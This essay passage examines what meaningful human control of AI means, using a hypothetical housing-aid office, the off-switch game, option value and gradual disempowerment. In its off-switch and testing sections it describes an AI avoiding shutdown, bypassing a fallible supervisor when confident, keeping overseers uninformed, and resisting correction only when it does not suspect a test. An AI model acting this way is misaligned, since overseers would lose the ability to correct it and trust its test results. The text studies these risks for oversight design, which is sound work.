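People debating autonomous weapons ran into the same difficulty earlier. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapon systems. The term became popular because a person can be "in the loop" and still control nothing important. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on makes the final decision on each strike, but has no information to base it on.

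*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to define what the soldier lacks. It builds on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action when it comes from a process that is their own and that would respond to strong reasons for acting differently. Someone with agoraphobia who sees a stranger in danger outside may recognise every reason to help and still be unable to leave the house. Their behaviour comes from their own mind, but they do not control it in the sense that matters for blame. The paper applies this theory to people and machines that act together, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

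Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. The term comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which my belief that it is raining counts as knowledge only if I would not believe it if it were dry. One image classifier appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies without error, but it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A housing system might similarly learn that applicants who come through a certain advice centre are nearly always eligible. Its error rate would be low until the centre began helping people regardless of eligibility.

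A system can be accurate and still fail to track people's reasons. The west office's system fails this tracking condition because it would keep giving the same answers after the council changed its priorities.

Tracing requires that people can follow an outcome back to at least one human being along the chain of design and operation. That person need not have been in control at the last moment, just as a drunk driver who cannot steer when the crash happens is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airliners whose collision avoidance systems steer them out of danger in a split second. The pilot can override the system, but the usual policy is to leave it alone. The pilot's duty is to check beforehand that the cockpit will allow the right action when it matters, relying on engineers and inspectors for much of that check. If one of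 them failed to understand or test the equipment properly, that person may be responsible for an accident instead.

In the hardship example, the supervisor's signature is on every decision, but the supervisor did not understand the case in 85.5% of them. A tenant who asked who was responsible might have to go back to the manager who approved the system. If that manager knew how the system weighed the options and where it tended to fail, the decision might satisfy the tracing condition. If the manager had seen only a sales presentation, the decision would not satisfy it, even though the supervisor had the right to override the system.

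Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven depart from the override view by saying that the reasons a system tracks need not be those of the person operating it, and may be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers. Suppose a caseworker overrides a correct refusal because the applicant is his cousin. He has made the final decision, but the office now responds less well to the council's reasons than if he had been unable to interfere. An office where no caseworker can change an output, but where a council vote changes the next morning's decisions, might still be under meaningful human control.

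Liu and Xu go further, requiring that people be able to understand how an AI system reaches its decisions and intervene effectively. If a doctor disputes a diagnosis, the doctor must be able to change it, and the change must take effect. They would let AI systems handle low-risk work alone, require supervision for moderate risks, and confine AI to a supporting role where the risk is high, with people making the final decision. The hardship example shows how little the last requirement may achieve, since the AI system there only makes recommendations and is therefore formally a support tool.

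Whether tracking or intervention matters more probably depends on what is likely to go wrong. Letting individual caseworkers override the system helps with cases the council never imagined. It also lets in the caseworkers' prejudices and errors, which a system that tracked the council's reasons would exclude. Neither arrangement settles whose reasons count. The treasurer and the tenants' union could agree on exactly how the housing system behaves and still disagree about whether it tracks the relevant reasons, because they disagree about which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and also that a system under meaningful human control may be used for bad ends. Liu and Xu note that "meaningful human control" still has no universally accepted definition.

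### The off-switch game

Simon's definition also required the worker to comply. A system that only prints recommendations can't refuse an override, but many AI systems now take actions themselves. An AI agent that can pay landlords, send letters and edit case files could complete a payment before the supervisor has seen it.

Such a system could have a reason to avoid being stopped even without an instinct for self-preservation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that a system whose only objective is to fetch the coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep anyone from switching it off. Earlier attempts to remove this reason added a correction to the system's objective, but at best they made the system indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked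 for conditions under which a system would prefer to leave the switch alone.

In their game, the system moves first. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The system tries to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is.

Let p now be the probability that an action is good, and suppose that a good action is worth +10 to the human and a bad one −10. Acting without asking is worth, on average,

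10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1).

At p = 0.6, that is 2. A human who never makes a mistake would allow the good actions and stop the bad ones, so waiting is worth 10p, or 6. Waiting is better for the human because the system learns from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a faultless human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the system is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

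Real supervisors make mistakes. If the human misjudges good and bad actions equally often, with probability ε, waiting is worth

10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε).

For a system that would otherwise act (p above 0.5), this is greater than 10(2p − 1) only when

ε < 1 − p.

The system therefore gains by waiting for a person only if that person is wrong less often than it is. At p = 0.6, the person must be wrong less than 40% of the time, and at p = 0.95, less than 5%. If a supervisor is right 90% of the time, a system at p = 0.6 would do better to consult her, but a system at p = 0.95 would do better, by its own estimate, to act without her.

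Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the point with a self-driving car that takes a very small child to nursery alone. A careful designer would not put an off switch within the child's reach. Few people would object to that, but the same argument applies to an adult whose judgement falls only slightly short of the system's.

The two kinds of mistake affect the result differently. A supervisor who approves everything stops no bad actions, but waiting for her is worth exactly as much as acting alone, so the system has no reason to bypass her. By contrast, at p = 0.95, waiting is worth less than acting alone if the supervisor catches every bad action but also stops more than about 5.3% of the good ones. In the game, a system therefore has the least reason to defer to people who use an override often and imperfectly. If an office had only seen its system comply with a supervisor who approved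 nearly everything, even for years, it would know little about how the system would behave under a stricter supervisor.

### Uncertainty and overconfidence

The result depends on the system's estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose the system puts the probability that its actions are good at 0.95, when only 60% are, and the supervisor errs in 20% of cases. The system estimates that acting is worth 9 and waiting for review 7.5, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and waiting 4, so the system has avoided a review that would have doubled the value of its work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

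They also give a formula for a system that is unsure how much an action is worth, not just whether it is good. If its estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better, and E[π′] is its average. Pr(C) is the probability that the human reverses what the system would have done. The first term grows with the system's uncertainty and with the human's ability to tell better actions from worse ones. The second is the loss the reversals would cause if they came at random. If the human's decisions are unrelated to the quality of the action, the first term is zero and the system gains nothing by waiting.

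*The Off-Switch Game* combines this formula with a model of a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises such assumptions as "typically not realistic" and works out the system's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human error. That choice depends on only five statistics. The more general result still depends on human competence, but it helps designers who know something about how their users go wrong.

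Designers could try to keep a system deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the system's incentive to wait but reduces the value of what it does, and that the loss is sharper when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that their game is limited because the human's decision is the only new information about what the human wants. A system with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and decide for itself whether to go ahead. A housing system with access to tenants' files, council minutes and past rulings would have many such sources.

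An AI system can also escape correction more quietly, by leaving its supervisor uninformed. In Aghion and Tirole's model of a subordinate and a superior with formal authority, let e be his chance of getting his way when she is uninformed, and let β be the value to him of her favourite option as a share of the value of his own. He gains from helping her understand a case only if β is greater than e. A caseworker with e = 0.5 passes that test if his aims overlap moderately with hers, while an AI system with e = 0.95 would pass only if its aims were almost exactly hers. The model concerns people with careers and private interests, and an AI system may have nothing equivalent, but if training did leave it with aims of its own, greater competence would make candour less attractive to it.

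### Developers' rules on accepting correction

Besides relying on such incentives, AI developers have begun to write deference into the rules for their models. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. It aims for models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section on oversight requires models to stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get round monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that they must flag evidence that oversight has been compromised and must not evade a restriction by delegating the forbidden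 task.

The rules also forbid a model from deciding on a user's behalf. It may point out that the user will probably regret an angry email, but it may not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they would make on reflection. Mowshowitz summarises the position as warning people that they are being foolish and then letting them be foolish. The same applies to instructions from software developers and from OpenAI itself.

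A rule like this requires more deference than the off-switch game would justify. If a system is right 95% of the time and its supervisor errs 20% of the time, waiting for her is worth 7.5 per action and acting is worth 9, so an office whose system always waits loses 1.5 each time. In return, the office has some protection if the 95% figure is wrong, and the supervisor keeps a say. Someone who thinks that only results matter would see the loss as waste unless the protection was worth at least as much.

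The rules also rank the people who may make corrections. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. If the housing office bought a product built on one of these models, its caseworkers would be users and the software firm would be the developer. The council would have no place in the ranking unless its contract gave it some control over the firm's instructions. According to Mowshowitz, instructions at the highest level can come only from the Model Spec. On the override view, then, a company that no tenant elected would hold part of the final authority over rent aid, though mostly over matters, such as safety limits, that the council might never want to change.

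These describe how models should behave, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". An office's system may also never get round an override only because it is not yet capable of doing so. That is weak reassurance, since it would shrink as models became more capable.

Tests of compliance are hard to interpret if the system can suspect that it is being tested. Suppose, as a worst case, that a system resists correction 10% of the time when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspected none of 100 tests, it would have about a 0.003% chance of passing them all. If it suspected 95 of them, only the other five would be informative, and it would have about a 59% chance of passing all five.

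Under one of OpenAI's new rules, quoted by Mowshowitz, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. A model that consistently followed this rule would behave much the same in tests as in real use, but testers would still have to find out whether a model follows it.

The housing office could avoid some of this difficulty by testing during ordinary work. A supervisor might halt a random selection of live payments each month and check whether the system waited, paid by another route or altered the file. Because the cases would be real, the system would be less likely to identify the halts as tests. The halts would delay some tenants' money, so the office would want to keep them short. They would also test only small corrections, and a system that waits a day for permission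 to pay a landlord might behave differently when the office tries to replace it.

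## The view that a system governs once it can no longer be removed

An office can lose the power to replace a system even if the system never resists. The housing office's AI system might obey every instruction, including an instruction to shut down, but the office might still be unable to stop using it because nobody else could decide 10,000 applications a year. On the removal view, this is when the system begins to govern. A council that could take the work back but leaves it with the system renews its permission every year. Once the council can't take the work back, the system keeps the work whether or not the council permits it.

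### Decisions, objectives and delegations

People may want to reverse a single decision, the objective, or the delegation. The office reverses a decision when it pays a tenant it had refused. The council reverses the objective when it changes the weights, for instance by counting a wrongful refusal as eight times as bad as a wrongful payment rather than four times. It reverses the delegation when it takes the work away from the system.

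Any of these can become impossible while the others remain easy. Suppose the council can change the weights at any meeting and has enough caseworkers to take over immediately. A refused tenant may still lose her home before anyone reads her appeal, and paying her afterwards won't get it back. Or suppose appeals take a day and the caseworkers are ready, but the supplier trained the weights into the system and can't alter them. The council then can't change its priorities without giving up the system.

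Irreversibility is hardest to notice when people can still overturn a system's decisions and change its goals but can no longer reverse the delegation itself. Suppose a council office uses a system to decide applications. Applicants win appeals every week, and when the council votes for new weights, the system applies them the next morning. But the caseworkers have left, their old forms no longer match the database, and nobody could run the office without the system. If whoever sets the goal governs, the council still governs the office. On the removal view, the council has lost something important, the ability to remove the system, even though nobody has yet asked for a change and been refused.

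The council could go back without restoring the old office, but it needs some workable alternative, which might be another firm's system. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about whole civilisations, which could recover from a disaster without reproducing today's institutions. If a rival could take over within a month, the office would depend on AI but not on its present supplier. If no rival could, and leaving would cost $15 million, the supplier could raise its charges by almost that much before the office would prefer to leave. The supplier would then have gained power over the council through the software, much as Wiener feared.

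### The value of a way back

Economists worked out the value of being able to reverse a decision while studying land development. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered how authorities should treat development that nobody can undo. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes their example, a virgin redwood forest that could be preserved or opened to clear-cut logging. If the authorities don't yet know what the forest is worth but expect to learn, logging it now would prevent them from using what they learn. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

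Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. Let θ stand for whatever the authorities will learn before the second period, and let B(0, θ) and B(1, θ) be the benefits in that period of preserving the land and of developing it. The option value of leaving the land alone in the first period is

E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]},

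where E means the average over everything θ might turn out to be. The left-hand term is the average benefit to someone who learns θ and then chooses. The right-hand term is the benefit to someone who has to choose on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns more can always ignore it.

Suppose the council is about to dismiss its caseworkers. It thinks the system has a 60% chance of saving $10 million over the next four years, compared with human decisions, and a 40% chance of losing $12 million. If the council has to keep the system, it can expect to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = $1.2 million. If it could find out which case it was in and return to caseworkers at no cost, it could expect to gain 0.6 × 10 = $6 million. The option to return is therefore worth the difference, $4.8 million. A council that looked only at the $1.2 million would approve the dismissals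 without counting the value of the option it was giving up.

Fisher stresses that postponing a choice has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting. If the auditors learn of errors only through successful appeals, and few applicants appeal, the council may not be able to tell from four more years of figures which case it is in. The spare caseworkers would then be useless as insurance. Good audits don't help either if the council can't act on them.

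Option value doesn't always favour delay. Sunstein points out that acting and waiting can often both cause irreversible losses. If the housing office keeps its old procedure for another year, it makes 1,200 wrong decisions instead of the 700 it would make with the system, and the households it wrongly refuses may lose homes they can't recover. The council might do best to install the system and pay to keep its caseworkers. Sunstein also notes that every act is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. In practice, what matters is how much it would cost to undo the effects.

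In practice, option value may matter less than other uncertainties. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, cites a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the value respondents put on another year to learn before committing was more than 75% of what they would pay, on average, for the improvements. For the housing office, deciding how to value an eviction could easily change the answer more than the option calculation does.

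### A right that officials have no reason to use

Suppose officials discover that the system will cause $12 million in losses over the next four years. Returning to human decisions costs $1 million in the first year of use, when the caseworkers are still on staff, but $15 million by the fifth, because the staff and their skills have gone. Officials who discover the fault in the first year save $11 million by removing the system. If they discover it in the fifth, they would pay $15 million to avoid losing $12 million, so they keep a system they know to be harmful. They still have the right to remove it, and the contract may require only 30 days' notice.

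If L is the loss from keeping a faulty system, K the cost of going back and q the chance that the system is faulty, the right to go back is worth

q × max(0, L − K)

before anyone knows about the fault. The table assumes that K rises by the same amount each year and that q is 40%.

| Year of use | Cost of going back ($ million) | Saved by going back from a faulty system ($ million) | Value of the right before anyone knows ($ million) |
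|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

By the fourth year, the right to remove the system has lost nearly all its value, though the council never voted to give it up. Each dismissal probably appeared in the accounts as a saving. If the council expects to learn the truth about the system in the fifth year, it could spend up to $880,000 a year, or $4.4 million over the five years, to keep the cost of going back at $1 million and still expect to break even.

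Officials may lose their reason to remove the system before the city does. If half of the $12 million falls on evicted tenants rather than the office's budget, the office counts a loss of only $6 million and has no reason to go back from the third year on. A councillor who looks only two years ahead, to the next election, also counts $6 million. Someone who looks six years ahead counts $18 million and would go back even in the fifth year. Whether a system can still be removed therefore depends partly on who counts the losses and how far ahead they look.

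Unlike the supervisor who had stopped studying her cases, the officials in the fifth year know exactly what is wrong, but they have no alternative they are willing to pay for.

### Why the cost of going back rises

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations that replace workers with AI make visible savings at once but use up the human abilities that keep complex systems governable. It calls the shortfall in those abilities "capability debt", by analogy with the technical debt that programmers build up when they put off maintenance. It also warns that cutting junior jobs threatens the supply of experts. Suppose the housing office has 40 caseworkers and dismisses nobody, but stops hiring. If a tenth of them leave each year, about 24 remain after five years and 14 after ten, and those who remain have had less practice.

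The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the argument for it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* points to software development, where AI output was still uneven and depended heavily on people to judge, check and maintain it. This dependence helps explain why losing skilled people would harm an organisation, but the example doesn't measure how fast people lose their skills. It may also become outdated quickly as coding systems improve. Better systems would need less day-to-day checking, but they would also give an organisation less reason to keep anyone who could do the work without them.

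*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, extends the mechanism to governments. Sahoo argues that when human deliberation has to compete with the speed of an algorithm, institutions treat deliberation as a bottleneck and remove it, until nobody can contest what the systems do. This is a hypothesis about a future with far more capable AI, so measurements from today's government offices could not confirm every step.

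Relying on a system is also different from being unable to do without it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, does not treat deference as disempowering or problematic in itself. A caseworker who accepts every output may still be able to decide the cases alone.

The housing office could test whether its caseworkers can still decide applications without the system. Each month it could give them 50 random applications to decide unaided, and have auditors check the answers. If their true error rate were still 12%, the rate before the system arrived, the error rate in a year's sample of 600 would usually be within about 2.7 points of that, so a rise to 16% would probably show. Putting the caseworkers' answers into effect would mean about 30 more wrong decisions a year than using the system's. The office might therefore issue the system's answers and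 use the caseworkers' only for comparison, which would still give them some practice.

### Gradual disempowerment

How hard it is to go back also depends on what other institutions do. One housing office can hire caseworkers from the next city, but if every city has automated the work, there may be nobody to hire. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger argument of this kind about the economy, culture and the state.

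Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that social systems such as states and economies serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's labour and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, and soldiers drawn from the population may refuse to fire on it. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people may matter more than deliberate steering, but is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

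AI could remove institutions' need for human workers. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose business to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Once workers expect a task to be automated, they have less reason to learn it, which makes automation more likely. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue.

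People then become less able to steer institutions deliberately, too. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People who lose their wages have less to spend, and so less influence over what firms produce. Elections might continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A state that no longer needed its citizens' work would also lose less by ignoring their votes.

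Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend those profits to influence legislators and public opinion. Fixing one loss can also worsen another. If a state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, its citizens can eat, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them. People might eventually be unable to command resources, influence outcomes or reverse the change.

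A country as a whole could lose the ability to manage without AI systems even if every council set its own system's objective and every system pursued that objective faithfully. Tests of one office at a time would not detect this loss.

Each step is plausible, but Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separate evidence for every step in any path from handing over authority, through eroding human agency, to losing every realistic way of restoring it. The framework's starting point may also be wrong. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the framework assumes that institutions now serve people well enough for people to correct them, and that anyone who misjudges this has to re-examine everything that follows. For example, tenants whose housing office has always ignored them have less influence to lose.

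### Resistance, ownership and time

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual accounts leave out much of what societies do. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that always makes things worse and give little room to protests, strikes and political backlash, which would slow the process. Jedlička recalls the Luddites, who fought the introduction of power looms in 1811–1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, whose rioters destroyed threshing machines. More recently, unions in the creative industries have struck for rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide loss of human control less likely. If some countries kept human-run offices, others might be able to learn from them later.

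This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as the natural course of events, but a weaker argument that it won't happen, and Jedlička accepts that some paths may lead there. Jedlička also concedes that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived direct effect, and lists lock-in among the mechanisms that deserve more attention, since sunk costs and routines can make a choice hard to reverse whether or not it was technically superior. Kulveit and colleagues considered revolt, but thought that a state with advanced AI might predict and suppress it. For the removal view, the timing of resistance matters most, because protesters who want the housing office to go back are asking it to spend $1 million in the first year and $15 million in the fifth.

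*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, questions who would lose power. If wages disappear, income goes to the people who own capital. States could also tax any income that AI systems earned and give it to their citizens. The heads of governments and AI companies would want to keep control, and if their systems were truthful, they would get ample warning that they were losing it. The author therefore expects the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either to depend on AI systems with the wrong aims or to end with a few people holding most of the power. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than those outcomes.

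Kulveit answers this kind of hope in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. Each remedy moves the burden to another system that is also coming to rely less on people. Each is still reasonable alone, since states can regulate economies and culture can influence states. Owners keep their income only while courts and police enforce their property rights, so they too would need a state that still answered to them. Kulveit's reply shows that a remedy could fail, but not that all of them would fail together. Tenants might notice little difference between an office that a few owners controlled and one that nobody controlled, but the difference matters for deciding who governs, because in the first case the owners do.

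The notes also argue that gradual problems leave time to understand and fix them, perhaps with help from AI. But slow change helps only if people learn about a problem before it becomes too hard to reverse. In the housing example, each year of waiting adds $3.5 million to the cost of going back, and conclusive evidence that arrives in the fourth year leaves only $0.5 million to save.

### Roads, electricity and pensions

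Being hard to remove is not enough to make something govern. No modern country could tear up its roads, switch off its electricity or cancel its pensions without enormous harm, but few people would conclude that the roads govern it. Jedlička's account of railways includes another example, Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over how far apart the rails should be. Changing the distance became very expensive once companies had built their lines. The gauge constrains everyone who makes a train, but Parliament chose it, and the rails make no decisions.

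A system that cannot be removed governs only if it also keeps making decisions that bind people. A pension formula does not govern, because it only applies the rules that legislators passed. An electricity grid mostly carries current, but in a shortage somebody must choose which districts lose power. If an AI system makes that choice, it governs for those hours, even if the grid's operator could remove it the next day.

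It also matters whether the principal can change the system's answers without removing it. A legislature that can't realistically abolish pensions can still raise the pension age. Similarly, a council that can't run its housing office without the system but can change the weights overnight still makes most of the policy, and has much more power than the west office's council, which can't change anything. But it can change only the weights it has thought about, and the system's answers to other questions remain in effect until somebody notices them.

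A system that fills gaps in its objective governs a little from its first day, when the council could still remove it easily. Irreversibility therefore affects whether the council can take that power back, not whether the system governs. A system governs independently of its principal to the extent that it keeps making decisions that bind people, and the principal can neither change those decisions nor take the work away from the system without consequences it would find unacceptable.

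The last condition makes the result depend on the principal as well as the system. A national government might pay $15 million without much debate, while a small city could not, so the same software might be removable for the government but not for the city. This seems right, because poorer institutions have less power over their suppliers.

The comparison of costs may also leave out losses that money can't make up for. Sunstein treats such losses as different in kind, and as a reason to care about irreversibility that is separate from option value. His examples are endangered species and pristine places, but someone might say the same of a city's ability to decide for itself who gets help with the rent. On that view, officials in the fifth year could reasonably spend $15 million to stop $12 million in losses, because the extra $3 million would buy back the council's ability to choose.

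Before the system arrived, the office could not have run without its caseworkers either, and they governed a little whenever they decided what counted as "exceptional hardship". Yet hardly anyone would have said they had taken over from the council. One possible reason, based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, is that the caseworkers lived and paid rent in the city and could refuse an instruction they thought cruel. Some would have been prejudiced, and all could have gone on strike, but the council depended on people it also governed.

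## The view that deciding people's options is already governing

A tenant may apply for rent aid in a city where the council set the AI system's weights, caseworkers can stop any refusal, and the office could replace the system within a month. She has none of these powers, and if she is refused, she may lose her flat through arrangements she had no part in. For her, the system is already part of government because it helps decide what she can have and do. It may pursue the council's objective faithfully and still be an instrument of government, as a police force can. The important questions are then who governs through it and whether she can do anything about the result.

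### Power over people's options

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. The housing system can shape all three. A payment improves a tenant's prospects, the application form sets her options, and a letter calling her ineligible may convince her never to apply again.

Power over options is easy to miss. Suppose applicants can't continue past a page of the online form until they upload a signed tenancy agreement, and 300 eligible tenants a year have only a spoken one. Those tenants never become applicants, so they aren't counted in the office's 7% error rate, which covers only the 10,000 applications it still decides.

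Lazar illustrates this kind of power with Pre-Emptopolis, an imaginary online city whose designers have removed every way of breaking its rules. Nobody there can steal or assault anyone, so the city needs no laws or punishments, but it still makes sense to ask what gave the designers the right to decide which actions are possible. Lazar therefore defines governing broadly, as deciding the norms of an institution or community, putting them into practice and, if necessary, enforcing them. By that definition, even a system that applies the council's rule exactly, without deciding anything itself, does part of the governing.

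Jørgensen (2023) points out in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, a reply to Lazar, that the law has long worked this way too. Well into the 1880s, American law kept married women from holding property in their own names by defining a wife as an extension of her husband's legal person rather than by forbidding anything. Women could not get credit in their own names until 1974. Jørgensen would start from the people who are governed, rather than the ruler, and ask which options those people need. This seems right for the housing office, since a paper form could have shut out the same 300 tenants. Automation makes a narrower difference. Jørgensen notes that automated rules leave officials fewer chances not to enforce them, whereas a clerk at a counter might have accepted a letter from the landlord.

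Many things besides forms may govern people by limiting their options, but they can differ in how much power they involve. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, measures power by how strongly it affects someone, how much of her life it reaches and how many people are subject to the same holder. Jørgensen's examples include park benches with armrests that stop people from lying down. The armrests matter a great deal to someone with nowhere else to sleep and hardly at all to anyone else. A refusal of rent aid affects one part of a tenant's life, but severely.

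Lazar's lecture is mainly about systems that stand between people, such as social media platforms and chatbots. It leaves out software that only helps officials decide, which *Automatic Authorities* includes. When a public body uses AI to allocate housing or welfare, Lazar argues, it exercises power over those who receive help and those who don't. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, call this kind of allocation an act of rule and criticise both European and American regulation for not addressing who authorised it.

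### Ends, procedures and authority

Even if the council uses its power well, it meets only one of Lazar's three standards. Power should serve justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and be held by people with proper authority, which most philosophers call legitimacy. The standards come from individual liberty, equality between citizens, and people's ability to shape the terms on which they live together. If a housing director treats every tenant fairly but is not obliged to, the tenants remain exposed to a change of mind. If the director alone decides what counts as fair, the tenants are also not the director's equals. Good results may sometimes outweigh these objections, as in an emergency, but the objections still stand.

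The fall in errors from 12% to 7% is evidence about ends. Judging the procedures requires knowing whether the office treats like cases alike, whether tenants can find out and challenge what it did, and whether anyone loses a job for misusing the system. Lazar adds that people should be able to resist when these safeguards fail. They can disobey a by-law in public, because it depends on people knowing about it and mostly choosing to obey, whereas the upload page works whether or not anyone agrees with it.

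Someone can make a reasonable decision without having the authority to make it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted phone apps that would trace infected people's contacts, which on most phones required Google's and Apple's cooperation. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they weighed privacy and public health correctly, but objects that the choice belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries. Similarly, Lazar finds the decisions of Facebook's Oversight Board often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but the board exists because Facebook decided to create it.

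The housing office has an easier case, because voters elect the council. But if the council voted only to "modernise the housing office", it has not obviously authorised a particular ratio of wrongful refusals to wrongful payments, let alone the upload page.

### Domination

Philip Pettit's account of domination explains why a tenant might object to power that nobody has used against her. It belongs to the republican tradition in philosophy, which is unrelated to the US Republican Party. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) gives Pettit's 1996 definition: one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices that the other is in a position to make. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start at any time. The slave will probably also watch the master's moods and try to please him, so the power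 shapes the slave's behaviour even if the master does nothing.

For Pettit, interference is domination only when the person subject to it does not control it. Someone who drinks too much may be grateful to a friend for locking up the alcohol, and the friend does not dominate them if they control the arrangement. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

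Tenants might fail this test even at an office that uses no AI. Suppose a caseworker decides what counts as "exceptional hardship" and his decisions usually stand. A tenant may thank him warmly and not mention her three-week wait because she can't be sure he won't punish her for complaining, even if he has never punished anyone for it.

Pettit accepts that officials can have discretion if people can contest decisions, the state punishes abuse, the officials are trustworthy by local standards, citizens have equal influence over the laws that bind them, and those laws rest on reasons everyone can accept. A tenant who loses her case under these conditions has had bad luck, but she is not at the mercy of someone's ill will.

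### The case for replacing officials with machines

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, doubt that these conditions are enough. Police in many places may search someone on "reasonable suspicion". That standard is vague, and reviewers often defer to the officer. Even if citizens had equal influence over the standard and could complain afterwards, the person stopped would still depend on what the officer decides. Trust in officials is also hard to secure in practice. Pettit could reply that somebody has to apply the law, but Sparks and Jayaram think automation gives us an alternative.

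They argue that an automated system reduces domination in three ways. It is not an agent and has no will or intentions, so on Pettit's account it can't dominate anyone. It follows its rules without case-by-case discretion, which makes its decisions more consistent and, if the rules are open, easier to predict. Nobody needs to flatter it, because it has no moods and does not notice whether an applicant was polite.

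Suppose half of the housing office's 40 caseworkers would pay an applicant with a 0.35 probability of being eligible, and the other half would refuse. Whether she gets help with her rent then depends on which caseworker opens her file. A system with a published threshold of 0.2 would pay every applicant with that probability, and she could know this before she applied. The tenant who waited three weeks could also complain without worrying that it would hurt her case.

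Sparks and Jayaram reverse the usual worry about algocracy, since they see the official as the threat and the machine as a protection. Their argument does not depend on the machine making fewer mistakes, because a system that matched the caseworkers' 12% error rate would still spare tenants from having to please a caseworker.

### The makers' will, and domination without a dominator

One objection is that automation only moves discretion to the people who design or install the system, who choose its rules and so may impose their will in every case. Sparks and Jayaram reply that this is still an improvement, because a general rule fixed in advance doesn't reflect anyone's attitude to a particular applicant. People can learn the rule and plan around it, and they have less need to win anyone's favour.

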